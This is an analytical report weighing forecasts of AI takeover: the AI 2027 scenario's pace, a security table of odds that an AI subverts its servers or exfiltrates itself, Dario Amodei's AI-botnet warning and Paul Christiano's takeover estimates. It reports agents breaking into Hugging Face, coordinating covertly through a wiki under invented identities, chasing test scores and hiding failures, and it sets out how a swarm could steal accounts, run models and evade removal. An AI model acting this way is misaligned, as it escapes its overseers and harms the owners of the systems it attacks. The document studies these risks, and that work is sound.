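The dispute is about whether each improvement speeds up research by more than it makes the next one harder. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months, and each one doubles the speed of research. If each is also one and a half times as hard as the last, the second takes nine months and the third under seven, so progress accelerates. If each is three times as hard, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows and the intelligence explosion ends, even though AI does all the work.

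Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the evidence can settle this yet. In a discussion with Kokotajlo published on 27 November (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips and data, would set off an intelligence explosion within three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, more than a decade from Kokotajlo's, though both know the same evidence.

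The AI Futures Project has made some concessions. In August 2026 it changed its model to reflect that a company must train a new system before it benefits from a better algorithm, which makes the fastest intelligence explosions less likely. In a quarter of his simulations, Brendan Halstead, a newer member of the group, also assumes that the step from automated coding to AI that beats the top experts takes at least six months, to allow for unforeseen delays.

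Real data cover only the early part of the acceleration. METR recently investigated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, though some of the report is redacted. This is evidence against the view that the feedback loop would stall immediately, but it comes from a company moving about twice as fast as before. A chip shortage could still limit progress at ten times the original speed.

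### The security supplement's grades and probabilities

Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) supplied the scenario's numbers on hacking. It measures skill by a "hacking horizon", a 50% time horizon measured against a top team of five professionals instead of a single expert. The AI must also cost no more than the team. An hour on this scale is up to five hours of one expert's work, so hacking horizons aren't interchangeable with the time horizons that AISI and Lyptus measured.

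Dean started from Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from professional hacking competitions. The longest took the fastest team 25 hours. Because organisers choose puzzles that have solutions, he assumed that ordinary hacking tasks take about five times as much work. He therefore gave an AI that can solve every Cybench puzzle a horizon of only five hours.

His table for OpenBrain's best internal model also gives the chance that the model would succeed in three kinds of rebellion:

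| | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking horizon | 50 minutes | 5 hours | 24 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
| Partial subversion | <1% | 1% | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| Full subversion | <1% | <1% | 3% | 10% | 50% |
| Self-exfiltration | <1% | <1% | 1% | 4% | 30% |

In partial subversion, the AI runs its own work on the company's servers, and people either don't know or can't stop it without shutting the machines down entirely. In full subversion, the AI controls the off switch for a whole cluster, so people have to intervene physically, for instance by cutting cables. In self-exfiltration, the AI places a copy of itself outside the buildings where its overseers want it to stay.

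The horizon grows from ten minutes in December 2024 to five hours in December 2026, doubling about every five months, which is close to the pace testers have since measured. It then doubles every three and a half weeks until it reaches 200,000 hours, a century of full-time work for the team. Dean had no hacking data for this second period and assumed that hacking skill would rise in step with the progress multiplier, so his dates for 2027 depend on the intelligence explosion.

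The probabilities also rest on thin evidence. In January 2025, Dean polled ten participants in an online session on AI security. They thought an AI would need a time horizon of about one working year to take over its own server in a data centre built to resist ordinary operations by foreign intelligence agencies, and a slightly longer one to copy itself out. OpenBrain's model reaches that horizon around October 2027. Dean then lowered the probabilities to allow for even stronger security by December. He cut the chance of self-exfiltration by DeepCent's model from 50% to 10%, keeping it above zero partly because an AI that writes most of the security code could leave itself a way through.

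The table's 80% chance that an AI seizes its servers by the end of 2027 applies only if AI develops as in the scenario and then makes the attempt. Someone who gives the scenario's pace a 20% chance, and thinks such an AI would try half the time, would put the overall chance at 0.2 × 0.5 × 80% = 8%. Even after full subversion, people could still stop the AI by cutting the power, if they noticed in time and were willing to do it.

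### How the overall pace has compared

At the end of September 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an early independent review, estimated that real events were about one month behind the scenario, though it covered only the predictions that were easiest to verify.

The AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The leading score on a standard coding test was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a forecast of 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The top American companies were at most two months apart, rather than three to nine months as in the scenario.

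A critical review at Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure relied on benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the AI 2027 team's own estimates, AI's speed-up of research had reached only 17% of the predicted level. The objection was serious because the scenario's intelligence explosion depends on that speed-up. A member of the team replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's projections. Revenue shows that the models are useful, but not that they speed up research.

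In August the group raised its estimate of actual progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. It also recorded a clear miss on the prediction that China would merge its AI companies into one national project in mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. The predicted six-month gap between Chinese and American models was about right, as the actual gap was seven months.

METR's investigation of Anthropic, published in November, then reversed the earlier conclusion about research speed. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which they place five months ahead of the scenario.

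The size of that lead depends on how METR's figure is converted, because it covers all progress while the scenario's multiplier covers only algorithms. If algorithms make up half of progress, a total speed-up of 1.7 requires a multiplier of about 2.4, which OpenBrain reaches around the start of 2027. By this cruder method, Anthropic is only a month or two ahead. At METR's low end of 1.3, AI's part would be a little over 1.2, and reality would still be behind the scenario.

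### Hacking came early, and protection came late

In AI 2027, the fictional AI Agent-1 is already good at hacking in late 2025. A real espionage campaign in September 2025, in which Claude did most of the work under human direction, fits this prediction well. In February, the scenario's authors judged that AI was very strong at helping human hackers but weren't sure how well it did alone, so the prediction was roughly on time.

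AI seems to have reached Dean's hacking grade for December 2026 early. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a practice network, would take one person 20 hours, so a team of five that divided the work evenly would need about four. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts in May 2026. On this measure, AI reached a horizon of about four hours seven months before Dean expected a five-hour horizon. One practice network with a planted route and no defenders is weak evidence for a grade meant to cover all hacking tasks, but GPT-6.2 Astra's later success on Zero Energy strengthens the case.

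Nobody has timed a human team on Zero Energy, so it is unknown whether models have also reached the 24-hour grade for April 2027. The story's description of an AI "a little worse than the best human hackers" is even harder to score, because models are better at some hacking skills than others. GPT-6 Astra, for example, is far better at breaking into networks than at avoiding detection.

In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 from the public in January 2027 because of its dangers. Anthropic took a similar step nine months earlier, in April 2026, when it restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners. In the scenario, China steals a leading model in February 2027.

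Real companies' defences have lagged behind those in the scenario, where OpenBrain's security can withstand criminal syndicates and disloyal employees by mid-2026. The AI Futures Project concluded in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had not reached that level, because neither was secure against current AI agents, though their protection of the model files may be better. Dean lowered his probabilities on the assumption of very strong security, so if real companies stay behind schedule, an AI with the same skill would have a better chance of copying itself out than his table gives.

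### Loss of control is mostly not yet due

AI 2027 dates very few of the events in its account of losing control before December 2026. Its models of 2025 and 2026 flatter their users and sometimes hide a failure in a staged test, but they don't attack anyone on their own initiative. Real models did so in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so this kind of misbehaviour came sooner than AI 2027 predicted.

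The real agents also misbehaved differently from Agent-4, which is patient, does good work and conceals its aims for months. They were reckless and fixated on a test score. They come closer to Agent-3, which AI 2027 dates to spring 2027 and describes as pursuing what looks good to its overseers without plotting against them. OpenAI found little sign that its agents had tried to deceive human reviewers, so there is no confirmed example of deliberate long-term deception by a very capable system, the step on which the scenario's catastrophe depends. In the scenario, this first happens in September 2027.

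Dean gave partial subversion a 1% chance of success in December 2026. The July attack is a poor early example of it, although the agents gained administrative access to groups of servers and nobody at OpenAI knew for days. Dean was estimating an AI's chances against the data centre that runs it, with strong security in place, and most of the servers in the July attack belonged to another company. The agents also did not try to hold on to anything when OpenAI ended the tests.

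In the scenario, OpenBrain's staff see warning signs, find an innocent explanation for each, and carry on. This already looks realistic, because OpenAI's staff did much the same when they let the tests continue after an alarm in June 2026. But they stopped the tests for good once they understood what had happened, and no rival two months behind seems to have tempted them to continue.

### How the authors have moved their dates

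The forecast dates moved later, then earlier again. The milestones also changed, so the rows below aren't strictly comparable. An "automated coder" is an AI that a company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human programmers. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a harder milestone, reached when a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
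|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Somewhat after 2027 | 2030 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

Newspapers reported the later dates forecast in January 2026 as a retreat. The Irish Examiner gave the early 2030s for automated coding and 2034 for superintelligence. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained of substantial errors in such articles. To reduce confusion, they also changed the default settings of their online model from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's. The dates had moved, but by less than a comparison of "2027" with "2034" suggests, because the median forecasts behind AI 2027 were already later than 2027 when the story was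 published.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the medians forward by about a year and a half. The length of coding tasks that new models could complete had kept growing fast, and the update shortened its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he reduced the length of tasks he thought an AI must complete 80% of the time to be able to automate coding, from three years to one.

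By August the group preferred a different measure, how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated a twofold speed-up at that point, assumed that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that automated coding corresponds to a speed-up of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts automated coding in May 2028. Extrapolations from AI companies' revenue and from the length of coding tasks gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found the agreement somewhat reassuring, although he had chosen the inputs to all three estimates himself.

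Until August, some of the group's members had been forecasting what would happen, and others what would happen if nobody slowed down. All the group's dates since then assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by a treaty or a pause would not prove them wrong.

METR's report on Anthropic caused the largest change in the forecasts. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, close to the scenario's date of August 2027, and give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028. In the runs of their full model that match a speed-up of 1.7, the median is February 2027. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might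 contain errors.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because most of them use data from one company and several rely on reports from its own staff. The results are consistent with the company's own statements. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the report, notes that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold, and calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds. Better measurements may not come quickly, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also conclude that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

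All these revisions concern when AI can do research, and none of them includes a new date for irreversible loss of control. Kokotajlo came closest to giving one in the November discussion with Erdil, when he said that unless AI companies slow down substantially, "probably we will lose control" and misaligned AIs will be in charge within about a couple of years. He rejected the suggestion that everyone will probably be dead by then.

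## Dario Amodei's warning of an AI botnet within 6 to 12 months

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned of a smaller disaster than the one Kokotajlo expects, but one that could come sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay published on 12 September, he wrote that within a year a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. Three days later, posts about the essay on X had passed 70 million views, according to 字母榜's Chinese explainer *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026).

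### What Amodei predicted

Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" with a persistent botnet. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Counted from publication, the 6-to-12-month window runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027.

Amodei had in mind a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, equally misaligned but more capable. He expects AI to become more capable quickly because, since about the summer, it has been doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI.

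Amodei hedged the forecast twice. "Capable of" limits it to what agents will be able to do, and "could" makes even that ability only a possibility. He gave no probability, so readers can't tell whether he meant 5% or 50%. Some coverage dropped part of this caution. The summary of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* describes rogue agents taking over the internet "in as little as six months", which omits "capable of" and the 12-month end of the range. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, also wrote of half a year.

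Amodei wrote that the damage would keep growing "from there" if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails, so this condition applies only to what happens after the first botnet. The 6–12 month forecast depends instead on the agents of 2027 being about as misaligned as those of July 2026.

### Whether control would be lost for good

Amodei did not forecast an irreversible loss of control. A persistent botnet is hard to remove, but he did not claim that people could never remove it. His damage figure of hundreds of billions of dollars also suggests something that people would recover from. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, or roughly $300 billion a day, so the damage would equal about one to three days of output. A literal, lasting takeover of the whole internet would surely cost more.

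On Apollo Research's scale, such damage would be more than a hundred times the upper limit for a Deviation. The botnet would probably count as a Bounded Loss of Control, which people can still contain.

In a separate argument about a more general loss of control, Amodei wrote that AI that improves AI could, if unchecked, outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He gave no date for this. According to Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, had shortly before agreed with a departing colleague who said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Hubinger put the chance of that above 10% within ten years. His estimate concerns a different event over a much longer period, so it doesn't support Amodei's timeline for the botnet.

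Amodei proposes slowing the growth of AI's abilities without halting training. Companies would first give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and finally governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised the same within hours.

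### The argument in five premises

Amodei stated the forecast in one sentence and did not spell out each step behind it. The argument seems to be this:

1. AI agents can already break into real organisations without human help.
2. Their abilities are growing so fast that the agents of 2027 will be far more capable.
3. Large numbers of agents can work together towards a shared aim.
4. The agents of 2027 will be about as misaligned as those of July 2026.
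5. Capable agents could build a botnet that survives attempts to remove it.

Therefore a swarm could, by September 2027, be capable of taking over the entire internet and might try to.

Measured evidence supports the first two premises. OpenAI's agents took over live systems at Hugging Face, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken over a hardened practice network in every run. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that pace, it grows 2.4-fold in six months and almost sixfold in twelve, and the models released since then have exceeded the estimate.

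Investigators have observed the third premise in practice, but nobody has measured it well. Franzen reports that METR found the agents in the Hugging Face case exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack. Some risked their own test scores to run experiments whose results might help the group. Earlier, other agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems had used a nearly abandoned German programmers' wiki as a noticeboard, leaving about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 invented identities.

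This cooperation is striking, but the conditions were easy. The agents at OpenAI had the same kind of task and the same scorer, so their aims coincided without bargaining. For most of the time, nobody was closing their channels or planting false messages, as defenders would against a hostile botnet. It is also unclear how much more a thousand agents can achieve than ten.

Evidence for the fourth premise is mixed. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's later models did severe harm less often than Mythos 5, but still far too often to be reassuring. This premise affects only whether an attack happens. If developers make agents behave better while their skills keep growing, Amodei could be right that agents will be able to build a botnet, even if none appears.

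The fifth premise has the least support. The July agents ran on OpenAI's own computers, so they never had to keep a model running on stolen machines while defenders searched for it.

The five premises do not establish the conclusion, because a botnet can be persistent but small. Reaching "the entire internet" requires a sixth premise about how far the botnet could spread. Suppose a forecaster gives 95% to the first premise, 80% to the second, 90% to the third, 40% to the fifth and 10% to the sixth, each assuming the earlier ones hold. Her probability that agents will have the ability is then about 2.7%. If she became certain of the first three, it would rise only to 4%. New evidence that AI can break into networks would therefore add little support for the literal claim compared with evidence about persistence and reach.

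### What an AI-run botnet would need

In March 2026, researchers described a "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent", a type of system close to the one Amodei fears. It could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without human supervision. It would be at least as skilled as a criminal gang with ten experienced hackers, several months and up to $1 million to spend on one operation. Such a system has to be good at hacking and able to keep itself running.

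| What the system needs | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Attacks on well-defended networks | Strong in tests without human defenders, plus the real attack on Hugging Face |
| Computing power | Agents have stolen accounts and servers, but are not known to have run their own models on them |
| Concealment | GPT-6 Astra scored only 52% on Irregular's tests of evasion |
| Upkeep, including money and coordination | Agents have coordinated through websites, but are not known to have paid their own costs |
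| Growth, through new copies and better methods | Agents have shared methods, but Anthropic found no attempt by its models to copy themselves elsewhere |

Computing power may be the hardest of these to get. An ordinary botnet can run on cheap devices because its program is tiny. The main file of WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017, was under four megabytes. A large open-weight model is 150 to 800 gigabytes, at least 40,000 times as large. The March researchers expected the first suitable model to need tens to hundreds of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, which hijacked devices such as security cameras don't have.

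An AI botnet would therefore probably run a small program on many ordinary devices and use a model on a few powerful machines to do the planning. If defenders could find and shut down those machines, they wouldn't have to clean every infected device.

The swarm could rent powerful machines with cryptocurrency, steal other people's cloud accounts, or pool hijacked gaming computers. The researchers thought the first two options would be easiest. In tests published in 2025, agents could rent cloud machines through the providers' software but failed every identity check. The models tested are now old, and forged documents have become easier to make. A stolen account can provide a lot of computing power, but a sudden jump in use may alert the provider. Gaming computers work together slowly and differ too much from one another.

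A swarm might accept these losses, but it would then survive only if it could steal accounts at least as fast as providers closed them. For example, a swarm that had 1,000 stolen accounts and lost 20% of them a day would need to steal 200 more each day to stay the same size. Nobody has measured how fast AI agents can steal accounts or how fast providers would close them.

The swarm would also need a model to run. A developer can protect its newest model by capping the data that leaves its data centres, which could make stealing such a large file take months instead of days. But the swarm could download an open-weight model. If open-weight models continue to lag by as much as they have recently, one that matches GPT-6.2 Astra will arrive between March and May 2027, near the start of Amodei's window.

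The March researchers also estimated when such systems might become possible, by projecting when AI would have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes an expert a month, which they counted as 192 hours. They projected late 2028 for software tasks, assuming the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, and spring 2030 for hacking tasks, assuming it doubles every eight months.

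Both doubling times now look too slow. In early 2026, Lyptus measured a doubling time of 5.7 months and, with a large token budget, a 50% horizon of 10.5 hours. At that rate, reaching 192 hours would take about 4.2 doublings, or 24 months, which gives early 2028. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of its trend. If later models keep that lead, they would reach 192 hours in summer 2027, within Amodei's window.

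Trends in hacking skill therefore do not rule out his timing. But as the March researchers pointed out, the tests do not measure long-term concealment or coordination between agents. A complete system is possible only once the last necessary ability is ready, so this calculation gives roughly the earliest date.

Even a system with all these abilities might not permanently threaten human control. The researchers thought that early versions could fail to cover their own costs and die out. Later ones might survive as a lasting nuisance that companies and police keep in check, as they do cybercriminals now. This containment could fail if AI learned to improve itself without the resources of a large AI company, or if a government sheltered the swarm's machines in return for money or intelligence. The researchers considered such outcomes unlikely but worth preparing for.

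### How the largest past botnets compare

Past botnets have been tiny compared with the internet. On 19 March 2026, the US Justice Department and authorities in Germany and Canada acted against four botnets that had together infected more than 3 million devices. Most were cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers, according to 字母榜. The operators rented them out to other criminals and used them for hundreds of thousands of attacks. Far more than a billion devices are online, so 3 million is well under 0.3% of them.

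The Mirai botnet infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day in 2016 and peaked at over 600,000 that November. Its early version used a crude method, trying 64 common username and password pairs on any device it could find, according to 字母榜, which cites a 2017 study involving the internet company Cloudflare. Mirai grew only about ninefold after the first day, probably because it began to run out of devices with such weak passwords.

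A botnet's size depends largely on how many machines share a weakness it can exploit, and AI could make the most difference here. Mirai spread by trying a fixed list of passwords. An AI swarm could look for new flaws when the old ones stopped working, so it might become much larger than Mirai. But each flaw exposes only the machines that run the affected software, and the same models help defenders find and repair flaws.

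The Morris worm of 1988 infected about 10% of all internet-connected computers within 24 hours, a far larger share than the four botnets of March 2026 reached. That was only a few thousand machines, and few of them had any protection. To infect 10% of an internet of a billion devices, a swarm would have to infect 100 million, more than thirty times the four botnets' total.

Past botnets give more support to the word "persistent" than to the idea of controlling the entire internet, which would be unprecedented. Large botnets have stayed active for years despite aggressive police work, because their machines are spread across many countries and the internet has no central point where defenders can cut them off. WannaCry and the Mozi botnet were easier to stop because they contained kill switches. An AI swarm might not have a kill switch, or might remove it, and could replace control servers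 after police seized them.

### The security experts' objections

Security specialists objected to the forecast within days. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), an Axios article of 15 September, quoted three who doubted it and two who took the danger more seriously.

Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at iVerify, called a takeover of the entire internet nearly impossible and very expensive, even for AI agents. The internet consists of many separate networks and technologies, so no single method would capture them all. Dhamani thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice.

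The best reply is that many networks depend on the same few suppliers. In 2024, one security company's faulty update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). A swarm that captured such a supplier could do enormous damage without breaking into each customer's network. But this supports the damage figure better than it supports the phrase "entire internet", because disrupting a network is much easier than controlling it.

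Cost is a weaker objection. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price of $168 per practice network, taking over a million networks one by one would cost $168 million. That is too much for most criminals but small compared with the damage Amodei described, and a swarm that stole its computing power would not have to pay it. Real networks may cost more to attack.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, made the strongest technical objection. An ordinary botnet costs its operators little once they have hijacked the devices, but a swarm continually needs models and computing power. If it uses a commercial model, the model's provider can see the activity and cut it off. If it uses an open-weight model, the attackers must pay for the computing. Either way, Lee said, defenders have "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

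The first of two replies to Lee is that the devices in the botnet don't all need AI. Agents could find a flaw and write an ordinary worm to exploit it, which would spread at almost no cost. Sabin reports that researchers at Calif have already used AI models to help build a worm that could hijack WeChat accounts and spread to their contacts without anyone clicking on anything. People directed that work, but it shows that a cheap botnet can run separately from the expensive model that helped build it. However, a worm with no model behind it would be no harder to remove than past worms. To persist as Amodei described, the botnet would need some agents to keep running and respond to the defenders, and Lee's leash would still apply to those agents.

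The other reply is that a swarm may come to rely less on data centres. In recent years, models that run on a single gaming graphics card have matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. If this pattern also held for hacking, then sometime between May and November 2027 a home computer could run a model that hacks as well as GPT-6.2 Astra. A swarm could then use ordinary people's computers, which are less conspicuous than data centres. Small models often do worse on specialised work than their general scores suggest, so the date could well be later.

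Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of Expel, called a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that anyone can invent science-fiction plots without having to show how the idea becomes reality. This is fair criticism of Amodei's single sentence, which didn't explain how a stronger swarm would go from breaking into systems to controlling the internet, but it is less fair to the general idea of a malicious swarm, since a swarm had attacked a real company two months earlier.

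Sabin added that the July agents had gone rogue in a hacking test with their safety classifiers turned off. The computing professor Vishal Misra told Ortutay that the agents had done what they were trained to do and that the test environments' security was "extremely lax". A repeat is less likely if companies learn from this, but the stronger swarm would be no less capable, and an open-weight model can run without any developer's classifiers from the start.

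### Who found the warning plausible

Two of the experts in the Axios article came closer to Amodei's view. Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security company Doppel, said persistent swarms could already cause "many billions" of dollars in damage, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. Jack Nelson, the security chief at Ivanti, thought thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption.

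Some evidence supports Madduluri's route. Investigators have linked OpenAI's agents to hundreds of malicious packages that appeared in May 2026 on RubyGems, a public repository of code used to build many programs. RubyGems had not confirmed the link by mid-September, according to 字母榜. An attack on such a repository can reach many organisations at once because they routinely install its packages.

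Neither Madduluri nor Nelson endorsed the full forecast. Madduluri spoke of billions of dollars rather than hundreds of billions, and Nelson spoke of disruption rather than takeover. Altman agreed with Amodei that the industry should slow down, but that doesn't mean he agreed on the date. Ortutay reports that some researchers find it increasingly plausible that AI could break away and follow its own agenda, but this concerns the botnet's motive, not its size. Some of the six experts named in the two articles consider costly attacks by swarms realistic, but none defends the prediction of a takeover of the entire internet by September 2027.

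### The charge of self-interest

Critics also questioned Anthropic's motives for issuing the warning. Trent argued that talk of existential risk serves the company as marketing, and that slowing the "frontier" protects companies already there from competitors. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, which gave it a further reason to look more powerful and more responsible than its rivals. Sharp (2026) accepted in *Some of All Fears* that anxiety about AI is rational, but called the public conversation of those ten days "absurd and irresponsible".

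The details of the plan partly support this charge. Franzen notes that the one step Anthropic took alone, letting in outside evaluators, does not require it to train its models more slowly. The steps that would slow Anthropic down also require its competitors to slow down.

But the warning could also hurt Anthropic. It makes regulation more likely, and investors may worry that the industry's products will soon be able to cause damage on a huge scale. A company that wanted only to sell shares might have warned of a milder danger. Amodei's motives are therefore hard to infer from the warning alone.

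The conflict of interest matters most for the parts of the forecast that depend on Amodei's judgement. Outsiders can check whether agents broke into Hugging Face and how fast hacking scores are rising, but not why he chose 6–12 months instead of, say, two to four years. He may have seen unreleased models that justify the shorter period, but he has not published evidence that would let others confirm it. His date therefore deserves some weight because of what he may know, but less than the same date from someone with no commercial stake.

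### What has happened since September

Developments since the essay have strengthened Amodei's premises about skill and speed, including his claim that AI abilities are accelerating. The Astra models' success on Zero Energy showed that AI can take over a hardened network from within, and METR estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before.

Misbehaviour by agents was also more widespread than the Hugging Face case suggested. Researchers had found at least ten more websites that OpenAI's agents used for unauthorised messages. *Dario Amodei Warned Rogue AI Bots Could Seize the 'Entire Internet.'* (Duprey, 2026) reported on 27 September that OpenAI was notifying dozens of organisations about incidents involving its agents. These discoveries support the premises about cooperation and misalignment, but they mostly concern what agents did before September, so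 they are not evidence that behaviour got worse afterwards.

The evidence on persistence and reach has hardly changed. The attacks that the NCSC and the FBI reported in the autumn came from people using AI, and nobody tried to remove the agents from Zero Energy. Nobody is known to have found a botnet that AI agents set up and kept running for their own purposes.

### How to judge the forecast in September 2027

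Amodei forecast an ability, so the absence of a disaster by 12 September 2027 would not by itself prove him wrong. Agents might be able to build such a botnet and never try. The literal claim is also almost impossible to confirm safely, because no test network can stand in for the entire internet. A real takeover would confirm it if agents acting without human direction controlled most major networks across many countries and kept control for weeks despite a coordinated effort to remove them.

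A weaker version of Amodei's warning is easier to test. Evaluators could give agents without safeguards a large practice network with varied systems and a live security team. The agents would have to install a working model on machines they had captured, spread by finding new flaws, and keep operating for a month while the team tried to remove them. If the best models of September 2027 can do this, Amodei will have been right about persistence, although "the entire internet" was an exaggeration. He will have been wrong about the central danger if the agents break in easily but lose every machine capable of running the model within a few days.

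If criminals used AI to build a record-breaking botnet, or an AI-written worm caused $100 billion in damage on human orders, that would show Amodei was right to worry about AI and hacking. It would not fulfill his forecast, which is about a misaligned swarm acting on its own. A small botnet that agents started without orders, and that survived several attempts to remove it, would be stronger evidence for the forecast even if it did little damage.

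A successful slowdown would make Amodei's prediction harder to judge. He based his dates on the pace of progress in September 2026. If companies slowed that pace substantially before the window closed, AI could fail to reach the predicted ability even if he had judged the original trend correctly. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would help, because they could record how fast abilities were growing and whether any company had slowed down.

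## Paul Christiano's forecast of a takeover within one to three years

People could probably recover from the botnet that Amodei described, but in November 2026 Paul Christiano warned of an irreversible disaster and said there was some risk of it within the next year.

When Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and he now runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit and its Safety and Security Committee. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is also a non-voting observer on the company's board.

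Christiano made the forecast in the Hinton Lectures, three talks in Toronto in the second week of November. Speaking as a private citizen, he added numbers in an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano* on 16 November.

### What Christiano means by a takeover

*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the start of the first lecture, where Christiano warned of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots", as people do now. In that situation, anyone who wanted to stop the systems, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the American military.

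Christiano's definition includes a takeover in which nobody dies, because it would still end human self-determination. However, he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, either during the takeover or soon afterwards if the environment became uninhabitable.

The definition doesn't mention permanence, but people could not realistically regain control from a system that even a president cannot stop, unless it later broke down or gave up power. Christiano used stronger wording in September, when he wrote of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026).

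Newspapers preferred to quote another line from the first lecture, that an AI accident is the most likely reason most people in the room will die. This claim covers the rest of their lives rather than three years, and it requires only that AI be more likely to kill them than any other single cause. Heart disease, the leading cause of death in the United States, accounts for about a fifth of deaths, so a lifetime risk from AI somewhat above 20% would be enough to make the claim true.

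### The figures and their conditions

| When | Event | Period | Christiano's figure | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | Irreversible loss of control | 1 year | 4% | None |
| September | Irreversible loss of control | 3 years | 15% | None |
| November lecture | Takeover | 3 years | "something like a coin flip" | Development goes as fast as possible |
| November lecture | Takeover | 3 years | "exceptionally high" | Realistic policy responses |
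| November interview | Takeover | 1 year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | None |
| November interview | Takeover | 1 year | "significantly more than" 10% | Full speed, without precautions that slow developers much |
| November interview | Superintelligence | 1 year | "maybe a 1/3 chance" | Development does not slow |

Christiano's estimates of a 10% chance of takeover within one year and a 50% chance within three rest on different assumptions. If they rested on the same ones, the chance of avoiding a takeover would be 90% in the first year and 50% over all three, so the chance of avoiding one in the second and third years together would be 0.5 / 0.9, or about 56%. Spread evenly, that is a risk of about 25% in each of those two years. Christiano would then seem to expect the annual risk to jump from 10% to about 25% at the end of 2027.

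Christiano made no such prediction. His 10% estimate accounts for developers possibly slowing down, while the 50% estimate assumes they race. A fair comparison requires his estimate of the first-year risk if developers race, which he gave only as "significantly more than" 10%.

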